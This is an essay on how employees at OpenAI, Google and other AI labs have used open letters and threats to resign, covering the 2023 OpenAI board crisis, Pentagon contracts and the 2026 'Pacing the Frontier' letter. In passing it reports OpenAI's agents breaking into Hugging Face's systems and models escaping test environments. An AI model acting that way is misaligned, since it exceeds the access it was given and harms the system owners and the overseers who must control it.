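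Sutskever changed sides under pressure from colleagues over the weekend. On Monday he signed the letter and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. At the trial, according to Piedmont Exedra, he said he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He denied having worried about his shares. He stood by his part in the dismissal, as the title of *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* indicates. So at least two of the most important signers had serious doubts about Altman when they demanded his return.

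The visible count of signatures also put pressure on ordinary employees. Colleagues called and messaged people who hesitated, begging them to sign. By Monday night only about 23 had not signed, and some of them may just have been away. If Altman returned, which looked increasingly likely, the few who had not asked for him back would be easy to identify. In Kuran's terms, the reputational reward for holding out had almost vanished.

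The safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner did not sign the letter, and according to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, he later mentioned pressure to do so. Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them. The letter did ask for independent directors, but it also suggested who they should be. Zvi suspected that many of those who had refused to sign were gone within six months. This could mean that OpenAI had punished them, but they may also have left because they disliked where the company was heading.

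Toner attributes much of the result to fear. In an interview reported in *OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*, she said that many employees had seen Altman retaliate against others and were scared to oppose him. She added that they had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or the destruction of the company. She is not a neutral witness, but Murati and Sutskever both testified that they had seen the choice in much the same way. None of this proves that most signers were reluctant. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* quoted Noam Brown, a research scientist, who said "This is not a civil war" and insisted that everyone was united.

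### Did the staff defend OpenAI's mission or defeat it?

Many employees believed that they were protecting the mission. Four directors had removed a popular chief executive without warning and would not give examples of what he had done wrong. Even Shear, the replacement they had chosen, wrote that they had handled the process and communications "very badly". An employee who cared about safety could reasonably think that OpenAI would do more good if it survived than if it collapsed, and that directors who could not explain such a decision should not be making decisions about superhuman AI.

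Sutskever's testimony supports much of this. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo named several people who could have confirmed its claims, but he had not spoken to them and did not know whether anyone else had. He had believed what Murati told him about a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo, and acknowledged in 2025 that he knew about it second-hand.

The outside review was also more favorable to Altman than the old board had been. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary of its conclusions in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its powers after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI did not publish a full report, so outsiders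 cannot check how the lawyers reached these conclusions. Altman had texted Nadella to suggest that the new board consist of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and that Taylor handle the investigation. Sutskever, however, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers.

The opposite account is that the staff disabled a safeguard the first time anyone used it. Toner said in an interview covered by Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* that the board existed to make sure the public good came before profit. It could not do that if the chief executive misled it. According to Fortune (2024), Toner accused Altman of withholding information and sometimes "outright lying to the board", and said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If this is true, WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety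 matters less than it seems to, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what they hear about safety reviews.

The people with the most to lose from the dismissal did much to organise the response. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Thrive's plan for the share sale gave every employee who held shares a reason to agree with Altman and Brockman. Microsoft would accept Altman's return to OpenAI only if the directors resigned and the company changed its governance so that nothing similar could happen again. Shear had offered an independent investigation with a report within 30 days, from which the staff would have learned whether the board had good reasons for the dismissal. The staff did not wait for the report, and waiting could have cost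 them a lot of money because the share sale was due to close in about a fortnight.

Both accounts fit most of the facts, partly because they explain different things. The board's silence explains why employees who weren't especially fond of Altman were willing to oppose it. The money and the help from executives explain how 747 employees did so in a day. Most of the staff seem to have wanted what Altman wanted, so "capture" hardly describes their case. The term fits better for employees who valued independent oversight and signed to save the company. They helped remove three of the four directors who had tried to exercise that oversight, and got a new board that was acceptable to Altman, whom it was supposed to oversee.

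### The safety researchers who left one at a time

On 30 November 2023 the new chairman, Taylor (2023), wrote that the board would concentrate on "stabilizing the company", finding qualified and diverse directors and improving governance, and that he intended to step down once this work was done. He was still chairman in May 2026. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that the new directors had worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

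About 30 people at OpenAI worked on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 16 remained by August. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the Superalignment team, resigned in May. OpenAI had set up the team to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, left in August, and at least seven other safety researchers left during those months.

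Nearly half the group had left, but Kokotajlo told Goldman that "it's not been like a coordinated thing" and described people "individually giving up". They made no joint demand, and OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged leavers from criticising the company. Even a joint threat from 14 safety researchers would have had far less force than the 2023 letter. Losing its whole staff would have left OpenAI with nothing to sell, but it could keep improving and selling its models without most of its long-term safety researchers, at least for a while.

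Some of the same people had probably signed the letter. Only about 23 employees did not sign, so if all 30 were already at OpenAI in November 2023, at least seven of them would have signed. Sutskever, who led them, signed it.

It is unclear how far the events of November caused the departures. Kokotajlo had been thinking of leaving before the crisis, but he told Goldman that the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". Sutskever testified that he left because he had a big new idea that suited a new company. Campbell had watched OpenAI turn from research towards products over several years. The Superalignment team had a grievance about computing power. OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the power the company had secured, but according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found that the team received only 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. The share sale and the letter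 did not create these pressures, though a board that still included Toner and McCauley might have resisted them.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after Leike left, and moved some of its members to other teams where they could do similar work. It also formed a safety committee and added Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to the board. Late in 2024 it told Campbell that it was closing her team as well. She could have looked for another job at the company but saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left.

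Twelve former employees supported Musk's side in a court filing in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them had concluded that the charter and mission were "used all along as a facade" to manipulate OpenAI's workers and the public. When the New Yorker asked in 2026 to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety (preventing human extinction), a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One spokesperson's reply is weak evidence about a large company, and some staff were still pressing OpenAI to be more careful that year. But by then the company had closed both teams responsible for preparing for the most dangerous systems.

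### The group that left without threatening to

Another group had already left OpenAI over its direction, without a public letter. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who both held senior posts, left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Dario Amodei may have tried to bargain first. In his memo, Sutskever criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's wish to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever did not know the exact conditions but thought Altman should have rejected them.

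A group that leaves to found a company does not need concessions from its old employer. Its members stay together and can set their own rules. The new company also gives people who leave later another place to work. A safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2020 had few places to do similar work on the strongest models. By 2024, a researcher who resigned could apply to a lab that former colleagues had built for that purpose. Some of the twelve former employees in the court filing were working at Anthropic by 2025.

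The exit also gave OpenAI's board an alternative to Altman. On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the others were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner called this false, according to Marketing AI Institute, and denied having arranged the call with Anthropic. The talks were very short. Sutskever remembered that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles, but not what they were.

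In 2023, Hetzner quoted two people who disagreed about what would happen if OpenAI broke up. Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance, thought that splitting up a talented team would slow innovation if its members achieve more together. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya expected scattered teams to produce more competition. Anthropic's history fits Palihapitiya's prediction better. Its founders continued capabilities work after leaving OpenAI and became a competitor, and by 2023 OpenAI's worried customers were asking Anthropic about switching. Whether their exit did more good than harm depends on how much a more careful lab improves other labs' behaviour and how much it makes them hurry. Carlsmith leaned towards thinking it did more good. People who believe that no company should be building such systems would say the exit backfired.

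## Letters from staff against military contracts

Employees who sign a letter to their employer commit to much less than those who sign a refusal pledge. They ask management to change a decision, but don't say what they will do if it refuses. Google's staff used this method to get the company out of a Pentagon project in 2018, but failed to keep it out of another in 2026.

### How a letter puts pressure on an employer

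A letter shows both managers and signers how many people object. Each signer also knows that the others have seen the same list, which doesn't happen when people complain privately. The letter can embarrass the company in front of customers, recruits and reporters. Few letters mention resignation, but managers will wonder how many signers might leave.

Managers who cared only about money could weigh all this against the contract. Let *n* be the number of signers, *q* the share of them who would leave if management ignored the letter, *L* the cost of losing one of them, and *E* the cost of the bad publicity. Let *B* be the profit from the contract and any later business it brings, and *R* the cost of whatever the customer might do to a supplier that refuses. The managers give way if

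*n* × *q* × *L* + *E* > *B* + *R*.

Nobody knows *q*, the share of signers who will leave, in advance, because a signature doesn't show whether the signer is prepared to resign. This gives an employer a reason to wait. Suppose 4,000 people sign, and managers expect 2 per cent of them to leave at a cost of $1 million each, for a total of $80 million. If only a dozen have left two months later, and nobody else seems about to, the expected loss falls to $12 million.

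### Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, in September 2017. Its software picked out objects in drone footage for human analysts to review, and the company called the work non-offensive. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the analysis as part of the military's targeting process. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. In internal emails that reporters later obtained, her colleagues put it at $15 million and hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

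Most staff heard about Maven early in 2018, and by April thousands had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They believed that Google "should not be in the business of war" (quoted in Farrant, 2026, *Google employees urge CEO to reject 'inhumane' classified military AI use*). They asked Pichai to cancel Maven and publish a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". About 4,000 people eventually signed, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), and about a dozen resigned.

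On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. She reportedly added that the backlash had been terrible for the company, which is more direct evidence than executives usually give that a protest changed their minds.

The Pentagon lost little, since Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Still, the signers got the change they had asked for, which was to Google's business rather than the Pentagon's.

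They also got a policy, though a narrower one than they wanted. On 7 June Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons meant mainly to hurt people or to help someone else do so, and surveillance that violated international norms. He wrote that Google would go on working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

That October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. Alex Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* credits the principles with the decision. They probably contributed, but Google might well have lost the contract anyway.

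### How Google dropped its ban on weapons

Google had written the principles and could rewrite them without anyone's consent. Staff who wanted stricter limits had little success. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024 employees who opposed the contract held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 within a week. Some of those dismissed said they had only watched, but Google maintained that all of them had taken part in disrupting its offices.

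Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter that year calling for an end to the company's military contracts. According to TechYes' *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*, they wrote that their concern was linked to reporting on Nimbus, not "about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". The letter had no apparent effect.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from the list Pichai had published in June 2018. The announcement, which Hassabis co-wrote, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. IBTimes UK reported that by December the Pentagon had launched a chatbot service for all its personnel that ran on Google's Gemini models.

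### The ultimatum to Anthropic

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Companies had 180 days to accept it. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to drop these limits, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

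President Trump told government departments to stop using Claude. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign companies. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

Google and OpenAI were negotiating with the Pentagon at the same time, so each could gain from Anthropic's refusal. On 26 February staff at both companies began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They accused the government of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", as quoted in WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. They urged their leaders to refuse permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, and to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Engadget's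 *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

The signers had identified an assurance problem among companies. Google might refuse if it were sure that OpenAI would, and vice versa. A joint letter could help if it convinced each company's leaders that the other's staff would hold their own leaders back. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February. WrittenlyHub soon afterwards counted 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, and the total was nearly 900 by 10 March. These numbers could not have reassured Google much about OpenAI, because the 93 made no threat, whereas 747 people had threatened to leave a much smaller OpenAI in November 2023.

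OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, a day after the letter appeared and hours after the government punished Anthropic. Earlier that day, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive wanted the same limits as Anthropic.

The letter's wording made it easy for OpenAI to sign a contract with the Pentagon and still claim to agree with its staff. The letter's signers named two uses of AI that they opposed but did not propose any contract terms to prevent them, such as a right to inspect or to refuse. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists both uses among the company's own red lines.

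### What OpenAI changed after the criticism

Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly called the restrictions "window dressing", and Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist there, did not think the deal was worth it. On 2 March OpenAI announced that it had renegotiated the contract. The passages it has published changed as follows.

| Subject | Original deal | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
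| General permission | All lawful purposes | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data that the Pentagon buys |
| Defence intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency | No exclusion in the published text | The Pentagon affirmed that they would need a new agreement |
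| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No change |

The second row matters most. US agencies can legally buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers, and AI can combine them into a profile of a person's life. Mills reported that the original wording would have left such data available. The amendment closed that gap. Before the change, Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, had insisted that the agreement already ruled this out, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*.

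Lawyers can still argue about how far the new clauses close the gap. The clauses forbid surveillance that is "intentional" or "deliberate", and the first applies "consistent with applicable laws", which the government has often interpreted loosely. On weapons, the contract only repeats existing limits in law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI relies more on practical safeguards. It runs the models on its own cloud with its own safety filters, keeps staff with security clearances involved and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. But according to TechRadar's *Human lives are already being lost*, Altman told employees that, in the Pentagon's view, OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions".

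Staff may have helped bring about the amendment. Altman first explained it in a message to them, admitting that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". But customers objected too, cancelling ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. All of this happened over one weekend, so nobody can separate the effect of the staff from that of the customers.

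The concession may also have been small. A Pentagon official told Mills that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, still resigned over the deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved "more deliberation than they got".

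### Google's staff try three times

Google's staff had more time, because their company did not sign until late April. They began with Turner's petition to Dean, which more than 100 people had signed by the time the New York Times reported it. The signers asked for Anthropic's two limits, which protected only Americans from surveillance. In a footnote, they explained that many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world but had left this out "to increase the probability of achieving our request". Turner regrets the omission and thinks they weakened their demand before anyone had asked them to.

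The court brief that Dean signed on 9 March had more than 30 signers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They signed in a personal capacity to support a commercial rival, arguing that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's competitiveness. Microsoft also filed a brief. Turner sent Google's lawyers several memos suggesting that Google file one too, but it did not.

The third attempt was a letter to Pichai, published on Monday 27 April with more than 600 signatures. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly. This time the signers asked Google to refuse all classified work. They argued that no one at Google can see what happens on a classified network, so the company could not tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to any limits. According to the organisers, Google had proposed wording that would prevent the Pentagon from using Gemini for domestic mass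 surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. The Pentagon wanted the wording to allow "all lawful uses".

Within hours, Google amended an existing contract to accept the Pentagon's wording. The only part of Google's own proposal that remains is a statement that the system "should not be used for" those two purposes. Experts Nolan consulted think the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to follow it.

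Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some real guarantee against mass surveillance and that Google's did not. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full control of its own filters. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undo the guarantee.

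Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed". In a memo, management told staff that Google "proudly" worked with the US military. Within a week the letter had about a thousand signatures, and some DeepMind staff in London had begun trying to unionize.

### Where Anthropic's case stands

Anthropic's refusal has led to two conflicting rulings, because the government used two different laws against the company. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled one of the designations illegal. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" and concluded that officials had wanted to punish the company for criticising them (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

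On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Officials had already planned to move all classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

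On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has overturned three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

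### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported value | $9 million to $15 million at first | Up to $200 million |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 600, later about 1,000 |
| Rough share of Alphabet's staff | 5% | 0.3%, later 0.5% |
| Time from letter to decision | About two months | Hours |
| Resignations | About a dozen | At least two |
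| Decision | Google did not renew | Google signed |

Many things changed between the two letters, and two cases are too few to isolate the effect of each change. But some explanations fit the evidence much better than others.

The size of the contract explains little. Even $200 million is only about 0.05 per cent of the 2025 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was more than $400 billion. Google may have cared more about the business that would follow, but it had similar hopes in 2018, when it could have earned $250 million a year from Maven and up to $10 billion from the cloud contract.

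Pressure from the government is the best-documented difference. Google left Maven without any formal penalty. By April 2026 it had seen the government cancel Anthropic's contracts and try to cut it off from military contractors, and Judge Lin later found that officials had wanted to "make a public example" of the company. In the inequality above, *R* had gone from almost nothing to a sum nobody could estimate. It is reasonable to infer that Pichai signed because of this pressure, but nobody has published evidence of his reasons.

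Google may have accepted weaker terms than OpenAI because it had more rival suppliers. Fear of the government cannot explain the difference, since OpenAI renegotiated its contract three days after the government turned on Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon was getting rid of Claude and needed a replacement, and Mills reported that the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI looked shaky unless the two sides settled the surveillance question. By the end of April OpenAI and xAI had both signed, so the Pentagon could do without Google. Fortune lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that agreed to similar contracts. Having so many rivals also gave Google an excuse, because reporters could hardly single out one company among six.

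Google had rivals in 2018 too, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. Since then the Pentagon has deliberately used several suppliers. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the contracts, said that it would "never again" rely on a single AI provider. According to the New York Times, some officials were also reluctant to depend on Google because its staff had forced it out of Maven. If so, the first letter's success gave the Pentagon another reason to spread its contracts so that a second letter would have less effect.

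The evidence is mixed on whether a weaker job market discourages protest. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers. A DeepMind researcher said automation was making internal protest harder. This is plausible for ordinary software engineers, who made up much of the Maven protest. But companies compete fiercely for experienced AI researchers, and Turner declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team after he left. Nobody has shown that fear of unemployment reduced the number of signatories in 2026.

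It is also conjecture that the 2024 dismissals deterred people from signing. Anyone at Google in 2026 would have known about them, and some surely stayed quiet as a result. But Google dismissed those people over sit-ins, and there are no reports of it dismissing anyone for signing the 2026 letters. The directors and vice presidents who signed by name had a great deal to lose and evidently thought the risk acceptable.

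There is better evidence that management had prepared. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She had left by then and may know this only from former colleagues, but people who were there in 2026 describe the effects. The DeepMind researcher said that many staff had never heard of the deal and some had never heard of the letter. Turner understood that Google discouraged organising in its large discussion channels, so he noted who reacted to his messages with a heart and wrote to them privately.

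Above all, Google negotiated in secret and signed the contract before the letter could spread. The Maven protesters had two months to collect names against a contract with a known expiry date, and managers could give way simply by not renewing it. To give way in 2026, Pichai would have had to break a contract the company had just signed. The low share of staff who signed the letter is partly a result of this, so it is weaker evidence of their opinions than it seems.

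The leaders' views had also changed. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, has said that co-founder Sergey Brin, the president of Alphabet at the time of Maven, disliked military uses of AI. Google removed the weapons ban a year before Hegseth's ultimatum, and Hassabis publicly defended the change. The Maven signers were probably pushing at least some executives towards a decision they could accept, whereas Pichai received the 2026 letter after Google had spent a year moving towards military work. Google still had limits on such work and withdrew from the drone-swarm contest, though no open letter had asked it to.

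## Letters asking governments to make a slowdown possible

A company can answer almost any staff demand by saying that a rival would do the work instead. That answer is hardest to rebut when staff want slower development, because a lab that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Some researchers have therefore written to governments, which could slow every lab at once.

### Why the labs want a referee

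Axios called the race between the labs a "classic prisoner's dilemma", and what a government would have to do depends on whether it is one. Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race, and each values the possible outcomes as follows.

| What the lab does | Its rival slows | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | 5 | 0 |
| Races, if it cares most about winning | 7 | 2 |
| Races, if it cares most about the danger | 4 | 2 |

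A lab that cares most about winning does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It is in a prisoner's dilemma, so no promise from the rival will change its choice. A lab that cares most about the danger would rather slow down if it could trust its rival to do the same. With these figures, it slows down if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above two thirds. This lab has an assurance problem, which a believable conditional pledge could solve.

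A government can help in both cases. If inspectors catch a racing lab with probability *d* and fine it *F*, racing costs an extra *d* × *F* on average. Once that exceeds 2, both kinds of lab do better by slowing, whatever the rival does. The fine has to be above 20 if inspectors catch only one offender in ten, but 2.3 is enough if they catch nine in ten, so better inspection makes a deal possible with much smaller fines. Experts quoted by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, thought the labs wanted a similar arrangement, with a neutral body that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

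Governments have the same collective action problem with one another, and no one can fine the United States or China. A letter that persuades the US government to act can therefore solve only part of the problem unless it also reaches an agreement with China.

### The letters of 2023 and 2025

Researchers and campaigners had published three well-known statements before the labs' own staff organised one.

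| Statement | What the signers wanted | Signers from the frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Labs to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if they refused | A few researchers |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and dozens of staff |
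| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Very few |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government to support work on tools for slowing development | More than 1,200 |

The Future of Life Institute, which had launched the pledge against autonomous weapons, published the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter. No lab paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, within four months. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology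 by experimenting on bacteria.

The extinction statement was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and made no specific request. Within six months of its publication, seven companies had given the White House voluntary safety commitments and the British government had held an international summit on AI safety. The statement probably made it easier for politicians to talk about extinction in public. But the White House had called the heads of the leading AI companies to a meeting before the statement appeared, so some of these steps would have happened anyway.

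More than 100,000 people signed the superintelligence statement, but no government has adopted the ban it calls for. The only letters that lab staff have signed in large numbers did not ask their employers to stop anything.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, staff at several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

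The letter ended with one request, that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI that develops AI. The signers did not say what the tools should be, who should control them or when anyone should use them. In the example above, technical tools would raise the chance of catching a lab that broke an agreement, and governance tools would set the penalty.

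The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day and later reached 1,290. Nearly half the early signers worked at Anthropic, where about a tenth of the staff signed, a far larger share than at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The count by company, which thezvi reproduced, is rough because it takes company sizes from LinkedIn.

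The senior signers from Anthropic included Amodei and four other co-founders, and those from OpenAI included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, signed too, as did John Schulman and Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI separately in 2024. In a comment that akrolsmir reproduces, Schulman said he wanted to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" and hoped the labs would start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

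OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The company also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed to research it had published the month before on AI that improves itself.

### Asking for an option instead of a slowdown

People who disagreed about whether to slow down could all sign a request to make a slowdown possible. Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee, who opposes stopping AI development, called the letter the first of its kind they had found reasonable. Others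 wanted far more than what they had requested in the letter. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development".

These comments are good evidence that the wording brought in people who would not have signed a stronger letter, but not of how many there were. Hardly any lab staff had signed the superintelligence statement nine months earlier, but since then AI had taken over much of the labs' coding, and the break-in had frightened many people. So a letter asking for an immediate slowdown might also have done much better in July 2026 than in October 2025.

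Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He went through the letter clause by clause and concluded that the signers were still "softpedaling". The signers had opened by writing that a better future was "not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts were arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was between 2 and 20 per cent or above 90, and that the authorities would close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in that way.

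Soares most sharply criticised the phrase "emerging risks". He thought a politician would take it to mean models that sometimes escape from a test environment, while many signers meant machines that replace humanity. Someone who read it as the politician did would expect better security and oversight to solve the problem, but Soares thought neither would hold back a self-improving superintelligence. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Even so, he was glad the letter existed and grateful to its organisers.

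The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but defended the decision not to use it. "Saying 'stop' would have lost a lot of signatories", he wrote, and he thought the organisers had said about as much as they could without losing important people and companies. He agreed that the wording was ambiguous and thought this was deliberate. Soares took the reference to "work already underway" as pretending that the labs had things under control, while Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House, which would find it easier to extend an existing policy than to adopt a new one.

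Mowshowitz is probably right about the signatures, but an ambiguous text makes each signature less informative. An official who sees Carroll's name and Ball's on the same list can't tell that Carroll expects to need a slowdown soon and Ball may never want one. After several chief executives called for slower development in September, the news article *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited the July letter as evidence of "broad backing" for their position, although the July signers had not asked anybody to slow down.

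### Staff pressure or company lobbying?

Staff letters usually put pressure on management, but one chief executive signed this one. Another, Sam Altman of OpenAI, told reporters the day after publication that his company had helped to shape the letter's language, according to Axios. He was in Washington that week to meet the commerce and treasury secretaries and a senator. mtslive, in *7/28*, listed his subjects as a preview of GPT-6, the Hugging Face break-in and the administration's plans for AI. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks before its staff signed the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI.

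The companies had good reasons to like the request, which required nothing of them immediately and moved responsibility for the pace of development to the government. They were also tired of unpredictable rules. Nolan reported that in the two months before the letter, the administration had made Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay another. An agreed international system might have suited them better than such orders.

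This evidence doesn't show that leaders captured the letter. If leaders and staff wanted different things, the most likely sign is the gap between the letter and what people like Carroll wanted. The letter may lack a request to slow down because OpenAI's communications staff removed it, which would be at least partial capture, or because the organisers left it out to build a majority among colleagues who mostly disagreed with it. Wildeford's account of the signers supports the second explanation, and Altman's remark doesn't rule out the first. Earlier drafts would help show which is right.

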